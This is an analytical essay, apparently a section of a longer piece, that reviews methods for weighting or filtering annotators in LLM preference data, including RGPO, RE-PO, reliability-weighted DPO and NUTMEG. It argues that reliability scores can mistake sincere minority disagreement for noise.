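Anthropic chose not to filter its data, but anyone who trains on it later can. In *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) used reward models to look for bad labels in Anthropic's comparisons. They trained ten reward models on the same data in different orders. For each pair of answers, they subtracted the rejected answer's score from the chosen answer's score and averaged the difference over the ten models. They call this average the preference strength.

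The preference strength was negative for about a quarter of the pairs, meaning that the reward models on average gave the rejected answer a higher score than the chosen one, even though they had trained on the annotator's label. Wang and colleagues call pairs with a clearly negative strength "incorrect". In one such pair, a user asks how to study efficiently, and the annotator chose the reply "That's a tough one" over a paragraph of study advice. The strength was −5.86. One version of their method converts this number into a soft label, which gives the annotator's choice a share of about 0.003 and the other answer the rest.

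That looks like a sensible way to correct a mistaken click. The evidence for the method in general is weaker. Wang and colleagues used GPT-4 as a stand-in for people's true preferences. Human labels matched GPT-4's only 16% of the time in the group of pairs with the lowest strength, compared with 96% in the group with the highest. So the reward models and GPT-4 tend to reject the same labels. We would expect this whether those labels were slips or came from people whose taste differs from that of the majority and of GPT-4.

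### RGPO and split votes

Wang and colleagues' method doesn't need to know who labelled a pair, but Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), which Huang and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, starts from the annotators. Huang and colleagues reasonably object that if designers reduce five votes to one winner, DPO training pushes just as hard on a 3–2 split as on a unanimous pair.

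Huang and colleagues say that differences in annotators' "capability, attention, and cultural background" make some annotators' labels much more reliable than others'. But cultural background can affect people's values as well as their understanding. A single reliability score therefore lowers an annotator's weight whether their labels differ because of noise or because of values.

RGPO first runs Dawid and Skene's algorithm on the votes. Each annotator votes for answer A, answer B or a tie, so her confusion matrix is three by three. The algorithm estimates these matrices together with a "latent true preference" for each pair. Designers then train on the most probable preference, or discard the pair if that preference is a tie.

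This stage can settle a split vote by estimating which annotators are more reliable. In one pair from MultiPref, a dataset with four labels per pair, two annotators preferred answer A and two preferred answer B to the question "What are good ways to keep my food warm?" RGPO chose A. Since the vote was tied, the result must come from the estimated confusion matrices and from how often each outcome occurs in the dataset. But two of the four annotators probably weren't wrong about keeping food warm in the way someone can be wrong about a dose of medicine.

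Training then gives each remaining pair a weight in the loss. To calculate it, RGPO leaves out tie votes and finds P, the share of the remaining annotators' total reliability that stands behind one of the answers. It measures how evenly they split with the entropy

H = −P log₂P − (1 − P) log₂(1 − P),

which is 1 for an even split and 0 for a unanimous vote. The weight of the pair is

½ × (tanh((1 − H)/λ) + 1),

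where tanh is a curve that rises from 0 towards 1 for positive numbers, and λ sets the scale. With equally reliable annotators and λ set to 1, as in the main experiments, the weights are as follows.

| Votes | 1 − H | Weight in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 1 | 0.88 |
| 4–1 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| 3–2 | 0.03 | 0.51 |
| 2–2 | 0 | 0.50 |

A 3–2 pair therefore keeps 58% of the weight of a unanimous one. Lowering the weight of split pairs doesn't in itself favour either side, and it can protect a minority, because training pushes the assistant less towards the majority's answer. But reliability scores weaken this protection when the dissenters have lower scores, because their votes count for less and the result looks closer to unanimous. When eight annotators with a reliability of 0.95 outvote two with 0.68, the pair's weight is 0.68, compared with 0.64 if all ten were equally reliable.

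The earlier stage can have a much larger effect than this. When three members of group B outvoted two members of group A on the joke, the noise model selected the preference of the two. RGPO would then train the assistant on that minority preference, at a weight of 0.50.

### Pairs that RGPO discards

RGPO also discards many pairs. On 10,461 MultiPref pairs, it inferred ties on 29.03%, compared with 12.27% under a simple unweighted vote. On 11,824 HelpSteer2 pairs, the shares were 31.90% and 11.71%. Huang and colleagues describe the additional ties as ambiguous cases that a simple vote would have forced into a winner and a loser.

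Many of these pairs are probably ambiguous, but annotators' reports of their own confidence don't suggest that most of the disagreement came from guessing. In MultiPref, annotators marked only 4% of their labels "not confident" or "random guess", and 69% "absolutely confident". Confident annotators can still be careless, but two who are each sure of opposite answers may also want different things from an assistant.

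Discarding a pair favours whatever habit the assistant learned from earlier training and from similar pairs that were kept. Huang and colleagues observe that annotators tend to agree on factual and mathematical pairs and disagree on creative writing and personal advice. RGPO therefore shifts training towards questions with clear answers and gives everyone's opinion, including the majority's, less influence on the others.

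RGPO also trained faster than DPO. For Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, an epoch (one pass through the MultiPref data) took 4,125 seconds with DPO and 3,355 with RGPO, or 19% less time. Huang and colleagues attribute this to a focus on high-quality signals. A simpler explanation is that RGPO had 19% fewer pairs to train on after dropping its additional ties.

### RGPO's results

Huang and colleagues combined RGPO with DPO and with two DPO variants, SimPO and IPO. They trained two open models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and tested them on two automated benchmarks. In AlpacaEval 2, a language model acts as judge, comparing a system's answers to 805 instructions with those of a GPT-4 model. The win rate is the percentage of comparisons the system wins. The table reports win rates corrected for the judge's bias toward long answers.

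| Data and method | Llama, without RGPO | Llama, with RGPO | Qwen, without RGPO | Qwen, with RGPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, DPO | 35.55 | 38.30 | 50.82 | 51.95 |
| MultiPref, SimPO | 60.45 | 63.29 | 73.09 | 80.05 |
| MultiPref, IPO | 42.04 | 42.94 | 54.56 | 55.82 |
| HelpSteer2, DPO | 28.78 | 31.82 | 44.34 | 46.42 |
| HelpSteer2, SimPO | 28.62 | 40.32 | 31.01 | 38.46 |
| HelpSteer2, IPO | 38.72 | 38.78 | 47.56 | 48.19 |

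RGPO raised every figure in the table. When the uncorrected win rates and Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult requests, are also included, it did better in 32 of 36 comparisons, and 15 of those improvements were statistically significant. The largest gains came where training with SimPO on HelpSteer2 had badly hurt performance. RGPO raised Llama's uncorrected win rate there from 12.31% to 25.60%, which is still below the 31.61% the model scored before any of this training.

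Most of RGPO's benefit comes from the estimation stage, which chooses and discards pairs and so can overrule or drop a dissenting group. In a test with DPO on MultiPref, Huang and colleagues kept this stage but removed the weights in the loss, and the corrected win rate was 37.48%, about 70% of the way from plain DPO to full RGPO. When they kept the weights and removed the estimation stage, the win rate was 35.77%, hardly better than plain DPO.

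The experiments use only annotators' ratings of helpfulness. Some are close to factual, as when two answers explain a piece of mathematics, while others are a matter of taste. None of them measures whether an answer is offensive or harmful, where we expect value disagreement to be sharpest. Huang and colleagues hope their work will help with the subjective tasks common in social uses of AI, but confirming this would require testing it on such tasks.

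HelpSteer2's published data doesn't identify the annotators, so Huang and colleagues used the position of each label in the record as a stand-in for a person. Everyone whose label came first became annotator 0. The reliability scores on this dataset therefore describe six label positions rather than individual people. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this, but they argue that the positions still differ systematically, since some have higher average scores and others show larger gaps between the two answers. They also argue that the gains on HelpSteer2 suggest these differences carry useful information.

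RGPO may also help mainly by discarding contested pairs, rather than by identifying reliable annotators. It can discard those pairs with almost any assignment of names to labels. Shuffling the annotators' names on MultiPref would test this. If RGPO worked about as well afterwards, its reliability scores would have contributed little.

### RE-PO and agreement with the model

RGPO needs several labels on the same pair, which most preference datasets lack. *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this requirement by using the language model's own predictions in place of other annotators' labels.

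Their method, Robust Enhanced Policy Optimization, gives each annotator k a reliability ηₖ, the probability that her label matches a "noise-free preference". Suppose that she chose one answer of a pair and that the model, as trained so far, gives that choice a probability of p. The probability that her label is correct is then

w = pηₖ / (pηₖ + (1 − p)(1 − ηₖ)).

This is Bayes' rule, with the model's prediction as the prior. Training treats w as a soft label, so the answer the annotator chose gets w and the other gets 1 − w. Her new reliability is the average w over all her labels. In practice, Cao and colleagues update it gradually after each small batch.

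Take Noor's reliability of 0.68, and suppose the model gives her choice a probability of 0.2. Then

w = 0.2 × 0.68 / (0.2 × 0.68 + 0.8 × 0.32) = 0.35.

Her label becomes a soft label that favours the answer she rejected by 65% to 35%. The update still moves the model towards her choice, because 35% is higher than the model's current probability of 20%. But RE-PO's push is only about 18% as strong as DPO's, which would move the probability towards 100%, and other people's labels on similar pairs can easily outweigh it. If her reliability fell below one half, the soft label would give her choice a lower probability than the model currently does, and each of her labels would move the model away from the answer she chose.

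Reliability in RE-PO therefore measures agreement with the model, which has learned from the other annotators and usually from earlier training too. Cao and colleagues started from models that already followed instructions well. They regard this as a safeguard, because a badly misaligned model could cause the method to treat wrong labels as reliable. It probably is a safeguard for factual questions, but for a joke about religion, it means the starting model's existing preferences partly determine whether Noor is rated as reliable.

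Cao and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to each annotator's true reliability if the model's probabilities already match the true preferences. To test this, they took GPT-4o's labels as the truth, added errors to copies of the dataset, and found that the estimates closely tracked the amount of error. The proof and the experiment both assume a single true preference, so neither applies to annotators who sincerely want different things.

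RE-PO improved DPO's corrected AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 28.5% to 35.5% on Mistral-7B and from 40.8% to 44.1% on Llama-3-8B. The data for these runs didn't identify annotators, so RE-PO treated the whole dataset as the work of one annotator. On MultiPref, which identifies its 227 annotators, the win rate rose from 28.8% to 31.8% on Mistral and from 36.7% to 41.1% on Llama. The gains on MultiPref were similar with a different automated judge, from DeepSeek.

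Part of the seven-point gain on Mistral depends on tuning. When Cao and colleagues changed the starting reliability or the speed of its updates, the win rate fell to between 30.1% and 33.4%, still better than plain DPO. Label smoothing, a cruder correction that softens every label by the same amount, beat RE-PO in two of eight combinations of model and training method.

The individual cases are more persuasive. In one, the task is to classify a text about a film with a single number, and both answers begin with the right number. The answer marked as better then invents and solves further problems, getting several wrong. RE-PO estimated the probability that this label was correct at 0.037. Few people would defend the label as a difference in values. RE-PO does find real mistakes, but two well-chosen examples can't show what else it flags.

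### Weights for comparisons instead of people

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, October 2026), the most recent of these methods, leaves annotators out of the calculation. It gives each comparison its own weight between 0 and 1, which has the same role as the annotator's η in Crowd-BT. A weight of 1 gives ordinary DPO, ½ makes the label uninformative, and 0 reverses the label.

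If every label had its own unrestricted weight, the model could fit any data by discounting the labels that contradict it, so a penalty keeps each weight at 1 unless the model's predictions strongly contradict the label. In the language-model experiments, a label starts to lose weight when the contradiction exceeds 0.85 standard deviations, using an estimate of spread that extreme values barely affect. At two standard deviations, the label's weight is about 0.66 after the first pass, and later passes can reduce it further.

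This has one clear advantage for Noor, which is that her dissent about religion can't lower her weight on drug doses, because she has no personal score. But whenever the model's predictions strongly contradict her label on a joke, that label loses weight just as it would under RE-PO. The loss is also harder to notice. A company that keeps reliability scores can see that believers score low, but here someone would have to add up the weights for each group, which is impossible if the dataset doesn't identify the annotators.

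Luo and colleagues tested the method by flipping labels at random, so they knew which ones were wrong. They trained a small Qwen model on 19,852 comparisons and used a reward model to compare its answers with those of a model trained with DPO on unflipped labels. A score of 50% means the two models are equally good.

| Share of labels flipped | DPO | Reliability-weighted DPO | Share of the correction that fell on flipped labels |
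|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50.0% | 52.8% | – |
| 10% | 45.9% | 53.4% | 26% |
| 20% | 41.7% | 53.7% | 43% |
| 30% | 34.5% | 55.1% | 51% |

Reliability-weighted DPO achieved impressive win rates, but PLC-DPO, a rival method from earlier in 2026, did about equally well. PLC-DPO spread its corrections over flipped and unflipped labels alike. Reliability-weighted DPO targeted flipped labels better, though not very accurately. At a flip rate of 10%, about three quarters of the weight it removed came from labels that nobody had flipped. Some of these were no doubt wrong already, since the original data wasn't perfect. Others must have been honest labels that the model failed to predict.

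Luo and colleagues also prove that some errors in detecting flipped labels are unavoidable with one label per comparison. If a label is equally likely to be flipped or not, even the best possible test, given the exact true preferences, misclassifies it with probability 1/(1 + e^|d|), where d is the difference between the two answers' true scores. This is 27% when the scores differ by one point and 5% when they differ by three, so flipped labels can't be reliably detected when the answers are close in score.

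The guarantees from Luo and colleagues are less reassuring when the flips aren't random. Their method starts from an ordinary DPO fit, which must already point roughly in the right direction, and they acknowledge that even a minority of flips can prevent this if the flips depend on features of the item. In simulations with such flips, the method's error in estimating the direction of people's preferences was 0.566, compared with 0.591 for ordinary DPO and 0.153 with correct labels. Sincere dissent looks much more like these flips than like random ones, because Noor disagrees with Ana about jokes on religion, not about a random 30% of all items.

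### Removed noise or removed dissent

The published results for the three training methods don't show whose labels lost weight. Huang and colleagues give the overall distribution of reliability scores. Cao and colleagues do the same for the 227 annotators of MultiPref, and describe a persistent tail of people with low reliability, whose labels are "systematically inconsistent with the model's evolving preferences". They call these annotators noisy, but random answers wouldn't be systematically inconsistent with anything, so at least some of the tail may be people with settled views. Luo and colleagues compare flipped with unflipped labels, but the flipped labels are noise they added themselves.

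MultiPref includes both ordinary annotators and domain experts, so even a simple comparison of the two groups' reliability scores would help show whether the scores measure accuracy. High scores for the experts on technical questions would support that reading. But if the experts scored low on those questions because the ordinary annotators outnumbered them, the scores would reflect agreement with the majority instead.

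The win rates can't fill this gap. If a method discards Ben's careless clicks, the assistant learns from cleaner data, its answers improve and the automated judge scores them higher. If the method instead discards Noor's objections, and the judge's scores favor the jokes group A likes, the assistant's answers move closer to group A's taste and the win rate rises again. If the benchmark contains hardly any prompts on which the groups differ, discarding her objections won't affect the win rate, so the win rate won't show the harm to her group. Adding a second automated judge, as Cao and colleagues did, guards against the quirks of one judge but not against a bias toward group A's taste that both have.

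Luo and colleagues' results suggest that a higher win rate does not always mean cleaner labels. Their method's win rate with the judge was 2.8 points higher than ordinary DPO's even when they had flipped no labels. But they also report that both their method and PLC-DPO became slightly worse at predicting which answers the original, clean labels favoured. The drop was small, but its direction should worry anyone who uses win rates as evidence of fidelity to annotators.

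Researchers could ask people from each group to compare the assistant's answers on divisive items before and after weighting. If both groups prefer the new answers, the weights probably removed noise. If group A prefers them and group B doesn't, the weights moved the assistant towards group A's preferences.

### The latent preference as a summary

Huang and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They describe the latent preference as a statistical estimator that combines diverse and possibly conflicting labels into one coherent signal, and write that it "is not intended to force a single objectively correct answer." In a summary for general readers, they also say that people may have different standards.

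Using a model with a simplifying assumption is defensible, because every pipeline that trains one assistant for everyone has to combine conflicting labels somehow, and there is no stronger reason to treat a majority vote as the truth. A company that wants to know what most of its annotators prefer can reasonably use an estimate that reduces the influence of random clicking.

But if the latent preference is only a summary, an annotator's reliability is only her closeness to that summary, and low reliability is no reason to give her less weight. We don't call a voter unreliable for supporting a small party, even though the election result summarizes the votes well. In the same passage as their disclaimer, Huang and colleagues justify different weights by saying that some annotators have expertise and give more accurate labels, while others may be noisy or adversarial. That explanation makes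 sense only if the latent preference is more than a summary, because labels can be accurate only if there is a correct answer.

They also say the scores account for difficulty, so that someone who labels many ambiguous pairs isn't unfairly penalised. Their equations don't seem to support this. If the model assigns equal probability to A and B on a pair, an annotator who chose A is credited with half a correct answer and half a mistake. A person who labels many such pairs therefore gets a lower score than someone equally careful who labels easy ones.

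Reliability can also be defined by an annotator's own values rather than her agreement with other people. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, a workshop paper, proposes modelling how well an annotator's choice is likely to match her true values, given her knowledge and judgment. For example, someone who values accuracy may prefer a confident answer because she doesn't know it is false. The proposed method corrects for her lack of knowledge. In a setting where such mistakes were likely, it produced preference models that put more value on factual accuracy than existing methods did. Under this definition, Noor's label on a joke would be unreliable if she had misread the joke, but not because Ana disagreed with her. But designers can't observe Noor's true values, so they would need other evidence that she had misread it.

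## Tests that separate careless labels from sincere disagreement

To find out why Noor's labels on religious jokes differ from Ana's, designers can ask Noor the same question twice, check whether a single answer key fits the whole pool, estimate a separate key for each group, or ask Noor for her reasons. No single test would be enough to show that Ben is careless, that Noor is sincere, and that a group that learned its drug doses from an out-of-date leaflet is mistaken.

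### Asking the same question twice

To measure test-retest reliability, designers show an annotator some items again well after she first labeled them and count how often her two answers match.

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and an annotator gives her settled answer except when she slips, which happens with probability e each time. Her two answers match if she slips neither time or both times, so the probability of a match is

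(1 − e)² + e².

A repetition test compares an annotator's answers only with her own earlier answers, so Noor's dissent doesn't lower her score. She and Ana each slip 5% of the time, so each matches her earlier answer on 90.5% of repeats, while someone who clicks at random matches on 50%. The noise model scored Noor low because it compared her labels with answers that came from Ana's group.

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between, and collecting 15 to 20 repeats per person, which is enough to find random clickers. If the pass mark is 15 matches out of 20, a random clicker passes about 2% of the time, and Noor fails less than 1% of the time. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that 500 repeats add $250 to a $5,000 project.

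Few people run the test, even though it requires so little. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) cites a 2025 count that found only 56 papers reporting it among more than 80,000 in the ACL Anthology, an archive of language technology research. Very few of the practitioners interviewed for the 2026 paper had run it either.

Ben gets a perfect score on a consistency check because he clicks "acceptable" on everything. Designers need something else to catch him, such as a few jokes that nobody would accept. A careful annotator who learned her doses from the out-of-date leaflet also passes, by giving the same wrong answer twice. So does someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" when the designers meant "supportive". Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that consistency checks can't detect this kind of misunderstanding.

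Honest annotators can also fail. Ghafouri and colleagues describe a person who would choose answer A over answer B in 75% of contexts, and they think such a weak preference can be worth training on. But if she answers the same question twice, afresh each time, her answers match only 62.5% of the time, which is closer to random clicking than to Noor's score.

People may also change their answers because they have learned something. For *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), annotators scored how subjective each text was, and two of them later scored 250 of the texts again. Their second scores correlated at 0.678 with each other, but only at 0.579 and 0.419 with their own first scores. They may have come to understand the scale the same way, in which case a rule that excludes inconsistent annotators would have penalised them for improving.

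Repeating a comparison overstates an annotator's consistency if she remembers her first answer and gives it again. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (Amidei, 2020) suggests a check that doesn't repeat any comparison. Someone who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. This test is weaker per item, since random clicks on the three comparisons contradict one another only a quarter of the time. It would also unfairly fail someone who judges each pair by a different quality, such as accuracy in one and tone in the next.

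### Inconsistent ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in two existing datasets. In PRISM, people scored AI systems' answers during conversations. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated how harmful each of 150 prompts was, from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (maximum harm).

Ghafouri and colleagues first found pairs of similar items that the same person had scored, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. They found 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683 in PRISM (20%) and 240 out of 673 in PluriHarms (36%). In an appendix, they report about 55% for PRISM using a much larger set of pairs, so the prevalence depends heavily on which pairs they count.

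The strictest comparison used only exact repeats in PRISM, where the same person scored the same answer to the same prompt from the same model more than once. In 44 cases, the scores differed by at least 15 points. The researchers read each of these cases and decided what had probably gone wrong.

| Their classification | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The annotator had no real preference | 25 | Scores of 10, 50 and 100 for the same reply to "Hello" |
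| She formed a preference on the spot | 14 | Scores of 87 and 54 for a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model |
| She misread the item or the scale | 4 | Scores of 47 and 1 for a reply that only repeated the prompt |
| She had a real but unsettled view | 1 | Scores of 63 and 85 for an answer that agreed with a political statement |

The table covers only 44 inconsistent cases, so it can't be used to estimate how many of the annotators' labels overall reflected no real preference. The classifications also depend on the researchers' view of what a sensible person might think. It is implausible that anyone would hold three different opinions of "Hi there! How can I help you today?", although the earlier conversation may have changed how the reply came across.

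PluriHarms contains no exact repeats, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared each person's ratings of prompts that asked for the same thing in different words. Across three such pairs, the two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of the 281 comparisons. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. One researcher judged which prompts were equivalent, and Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that someone could treat any difference in wording as meaningful.

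### How the filter changed verdicts on harm

The best-known result from this work is that filtering out inconsistent annotators changes the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the PluriHarms prompts. The filter doesn't use repeated questions, or even the reworded pairs. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated an inconsistency ratio for each person and theme:

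variance of her ratings within the theme ÷ variance of equally many of her ratings picked at random.

They interpret a ratio far below 1 as a sign that an annotator has stable preferences, and a ratio near 1 as a sign that her preferences are weak or absent. Suppose Carl and Dina rate many prompts like these four.

| Prompt | Carl | Dina |
|---|---|---|
| A mild question about self-harm | 90 | 20 |
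| A dangerous request about self-harm | 90 | 90 |
| A mild question about privacy | 20 | 20 |
| A dangerous request about privacy | 20 | 90 |

Carl's ratings depend only on the theme, so his ratio is 0. Dina's depend only on how dangerous the request is, so they vary as much within a theme as across the whole dataset, and her ratio is about 1. The measure therefore classes her preferences as weak or absent, although she follows a clear and sensible rule.

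PluriHarms contains many prompts of this kind. Li and colleagues had a language model write eleven versions, ranging from harmless to clearly harmful, of each of 5,692 starting prompts, and then selected 150 of the results. Prompts on the same theme can therefore differ in harmfulness by design, and an attentive annotator should rate them differently.

This makes another result harder to interpret. Annotators with ratios below the median rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the rest, and the correlation between annotators' ratios and their mean ratings was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that unstable judgments tend to be permissive. But people who object to whole topics may have high ratings and low ratios, while people who object only to the worst requests may have lower ratings and higher ratios. If so, the filter partly screens out a lenient outlook as well as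 unstable judgment. Demographic and psychological traits predicted almost none of the differences in the ratio, so checking the filter's effect on each demographic group could easily miss this.

The 18.6% figure is doubtful. In the appendix's simulation, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and took the majority verdict, counting a rating of 50 or more as harmful. The verdict changed on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%) when they drew only from the half of the pool with low ratios, and on 11 (7.3%) when they drew only from the half with high ratios. The published figure may come from adding these together, which gives 28 prompts, or 18.7%. If so, it combines the effects of two opposite filters, and keeping only the consistent annotators changes 11.3% of verdicts.

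Some of those changes would probably occur with any half of the pool, because Li and colleagues deliberately chose many borderline prompts, on which a few votes can decide the outcome. Ghafouri and colleagues also say it is an open question whether filtering by these measures improves a reward model.

### Correcting for slips without removing anyone

Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) used repeated questions to correct the labels of a whole pool of annotators in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*. They define an annotator's primary label as the one she would give most often if she labelled the same item many times. They use questions that people answered more than once to estimate the probability that a given label differs from the annotator's primary label. For datasets without repeats, they approximate this probability from patterns in the table of items and labels.

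The ten-person pool gives a simple version of the calculation. On a divisive joke, 20% of the annotators would object if nobody slipped. With a slip rate of 5%, the expected share of objections is 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.05, or 23%. Designers who know the slip rate can work backwards from the observed share:

(0.23 − 0.05) / (1 − 2 × 0.05) = 0.20.

The correction removes the slips but keeps the sincere objections, which the noise model almost completely hid.

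Gordon and colleagues wanted to know how often people would agree with a classifier's decisions. One common measure, ROC AUC, is the chance that a classifier gives a higher score to a random toxic comment than to a random harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1. On a popular toxicity dataset, classifiers reportedly scored 0.95 against the combined labels. Gordon and colleagues calculated that even a classifier that predicted every combined label would score only 0.73 against individual annotators' primary labels.

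If the estimate of slips is right, that loss reflects disagreement that would remain even if everyone labelled as carefully as they could. The correction changed scores very little on object recognition and other classic tasks. The method doesn't depend on sorting people into reliable and unreliable, but it shares the main weakness of repeated labelling, because someone who consistently misreads a comment has a wrong primary label.

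### Checking whether one answer key fits

Repetition tests each person separately, so it can't show whether the people who dissent agree with one another. Anthropologists test for this with cultural consensus theory, which A. Kimball Romney, Susan Weller and William Batchelder introduced in 1986. For example, an anthropologist might ask villagers a series of questions about illness without knowing the local answers. The theory estimates both the shared answers and how well each person knows them, much as Dawid and Skene's algorithm does, but it first checks whether the villagers share one set of answers.

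The input is a table of people's answers to questions on a single topic. Each person must answer independently. The calculation starts with the share of questions on which each pair of people gave the same answer. On questions with two possible answers, people who guess will match half the time, so the anthropologist doubles the share and subtracts 1. The result is 1 for identical answers and 0 for matches at the chance rate.

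If there is one answer key, two people agree beyond chance only because both know the answers. Their agreement, corrected for chance, is then the product of their competences, where competence is the share of answers a person knows. If Ana knows 90% of the answers and Carl knows 50%, their corrected agreement should be 0.45. One competence value per person therefore explains the agreement between every pair.

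Factor analysis shows how well a single answer key fits all the annotators. It breaks the table of agreement between annotators into patterns, each with an eigenvalue that measures how much of the agreement the pattern accounts for. By the usual rule, a single key fits if the first eigenvalue is at least three times the second and everyone has a positive score on the first pattern. Some later work suggests a stricter ratio, perhaps 5 to 1.

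Random clickers and sincere dissenters affect this test differently. A random clicker agrees with others only as often as chance would produce, so he gets a competence near zero and doesn't create a second pattern of answers. Sincere dissenters do create one, because they agree with one another but disagree with the rest. However, several people like Ben who all click "acceptable" also agree with one another, and they can look like a group with its own answer key unless the calculation allows for such habits.

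The test can easily miss a small group. In the ten-person pool, corrected agreement is 0.81 between two members of the same group and 0.32 between Ana and Noor. The next table gives the ratio of the first eigenvalue to the second for that pool and three variations, ignoring sampling error and setting each person's agreement with herself at 0.81.

| Size of the two groups | Divisive items | Ratio | Does one key fit by the 3 to 1 rule? |
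|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 10% | 9.0 | Yes |
| 5 and 5 | 30% | 2.3 | No |
| 8 and 2 | 30% | 5.3 | Yes |
| 8 and 2 | 50% | 4.0 | Yes |

With eight people in group A and two in group B, the ratio never falls below 4. It is lowest when half the items are divisive, because the two groups' labels are then unrelated and the eigenvalues are proportional to the groups' sizes. If more than half the items are divisive, members of B get negative scores and the test does detect them. If fewer than half are divisive, no group smaller than a quarter of this kind of pool can bring the ratio under 3. The 5 to 1 rule would detect B only once about 32% of the items were divisive.

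Once a pool has passed, the theory estimates everyone's competence against the single key. Noor's would be about 0.4 and Ana's 0.9, so Noor still gets the low score that the test should have prevented, and the passed test now appears to support it. Designers can make the test more sensitive by recruiting more members of small groups and by running it on one topic at a time. If they mix items about religious jokes with items about drug doses, agreement about the doses will hide the disagreement about the jokes.

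A single answer key can also fit the annotators' labels because the designers imposed it. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, retell a story about researchers who defined television violence so strictly that their annotators agreed closely. The results put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as an action series about a Texas Ranger, which few viewers would have done. The agreement showed that the annotators could follow the rules, but not that the rules captured what people mean by violence.

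Kraus and Kroll would treat disagreement as noise when annotators count how often a name appears in a document, and as information when annotators decide what is sexist. The eigenvalue test can challenge the assumption that a task is factual by finding two answer keys, but it can't show whether the second key comes from a shared mistake or from different values.

### Estimating a truth for each group

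*NUTMEG* starts from the groups. It adapts MACE, which assumes one true label per item, by allowing a different one for each group. According to the model, labels come about as follows:

1. For each item, every group gets its own true label, and all labels are equally likely beforehand.
2. When annotator j labels an item, she is sincere with probability θⱼ, which is her competence.
3. If she is sincere, she gives her own group's true label.
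4. If she isn't, she is spamming and picks a label by a fixed personal habit, whatever the item.

Write ξⱼ(l) for the probability that annotator j picks label l when she is spamming. If t is her group's true label, the probability that she gives label l is

θⱼ × [1 if l = t, otherwise 0] + (1 − θⱼ) × ξⱼ(l).

The fitting procedure works backwards from the labels to the group truths, competences and habits that best explain them.

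Three members of group B objected to the joke, and two members of group A accepted it. The single-truth noise model assigned a probability of about 97% to the joke being acceptable. If every annotator has a θ of 0.9 and otherwise guesses evenly between the two labels, each gives her group's label 95% of the time. *NUTMEG* would then assign a probability of 99.7% to the joke being acceptable to A and 99.99% to it being unacceptable to B. All five annotators would keep their high competence.

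The tests ran the model on simulated data, where the true answers are known. Each simulation had 150 annotators, split 80/20 between a majority and a minority, and 500 items with two possible labels. Every item received five labels, and up to 25% of labels came from spamming. The share of divisive items ranged from 0% to 100%.

As that share grew, majority vote, Dawid and Skene's algorithm, MACE and two other single-truth methods got steadily worse at recovering the minority's verdicts. *NUTMEG* recovered most of them, and it recovered the majority's verdicts nearly as well as the other methods did. Its estimates of annotators' competence correlated with their true competence at 0.81 on average, compared with 0.58 for MACE.

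These results show how damaging a single-truth assumption can be, but the test conditions favour *NUTMEG* because the simulated annotators behave exactly as the model assumes and the model is given each annotator's group. Even so, it overestimated the amount of disagreement when divisive items were very rare and underestimated it when nearly all items were divisive. If only one annotator from a minority group labelled an item, her careless label can be mistaken for the group's view.

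That is also why small groups need so many labels. In a second simulation, 20% of the items were divisive and 10% of the labels were spam. When the minority made up 30% of the annotators, five labels per item were enough to recover 92% of its verdicts. When it made up 10%, even 15 labels per item weren't enough to reach that accuracy. If five annotators were assigned to each item at random, about 59% of items would get no label from a group that small.

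An accuracy of 92% is less impressive than it may seem. If 20% of the items are divisive, designers who assumed that the minority always agrees with the majority would predict about 80% of the minority's verdicts correctly. Deliberately sending each item to several members of the small group is a more efficient remedy than collecting more labels from everyone. *NUTMEG* likewise recommends making sure that each group covers enough items.

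### Politeness, offensiveness and the choice of groups

The researchers also tested *NUTMEG* on real ratings of how polite and how offensive texts were. They divided the annotators by gender, age, race and education in turn, and trained language models to predict each group's labels. They then compared the predictions with labels from other annotators in the same groups.

For politeness, models trained on *NUTMEG*'s group labels predicted the distribution of people's labels better than models trained on a majority vote, on MACE's labels or on every annotator's raw labels. For offensiveness, the methods did not differ significantly. The researchers read the offensiveness items and found disagreements that seemed personal. Some people might object to an encouraging remark because it contains swearing, and some might forgive an unkind remark they take as sarcasm.

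People may disagree sincerely even when their views don't divide by age, gender, race or education. PluriHarms also supports this. Li and colleagues found that ten demographic and psychological characteristics significantly predicted a person's harm ratings but together explained only about 2% of the variation. Much of the variation came from the prompts, which Li and colleagues had designed to differ.

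The choice of groups has a large effect because the model treats any departure from one's own group as spam. If designers group annotators by religion, Noor's objections help determine her group's true label, and she scores as highly competent. If they group annotators by age, the same objections differ from most of her age group's labels, and her competence score falls just as it did under the single-truth model. Minorities within Noor's religion have the same problem even when annotators are grouped by religion, since the model gives each group only one true label.

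Designers could let a computer group people by how they label, which *NUTMEG* suggests but doesn't test. This might find groups that questionnaires don't cover. It might also group Ben with everyone else who always clicks "acceptable", then report that the group finds every joke acceptable and that its members are highly competent.

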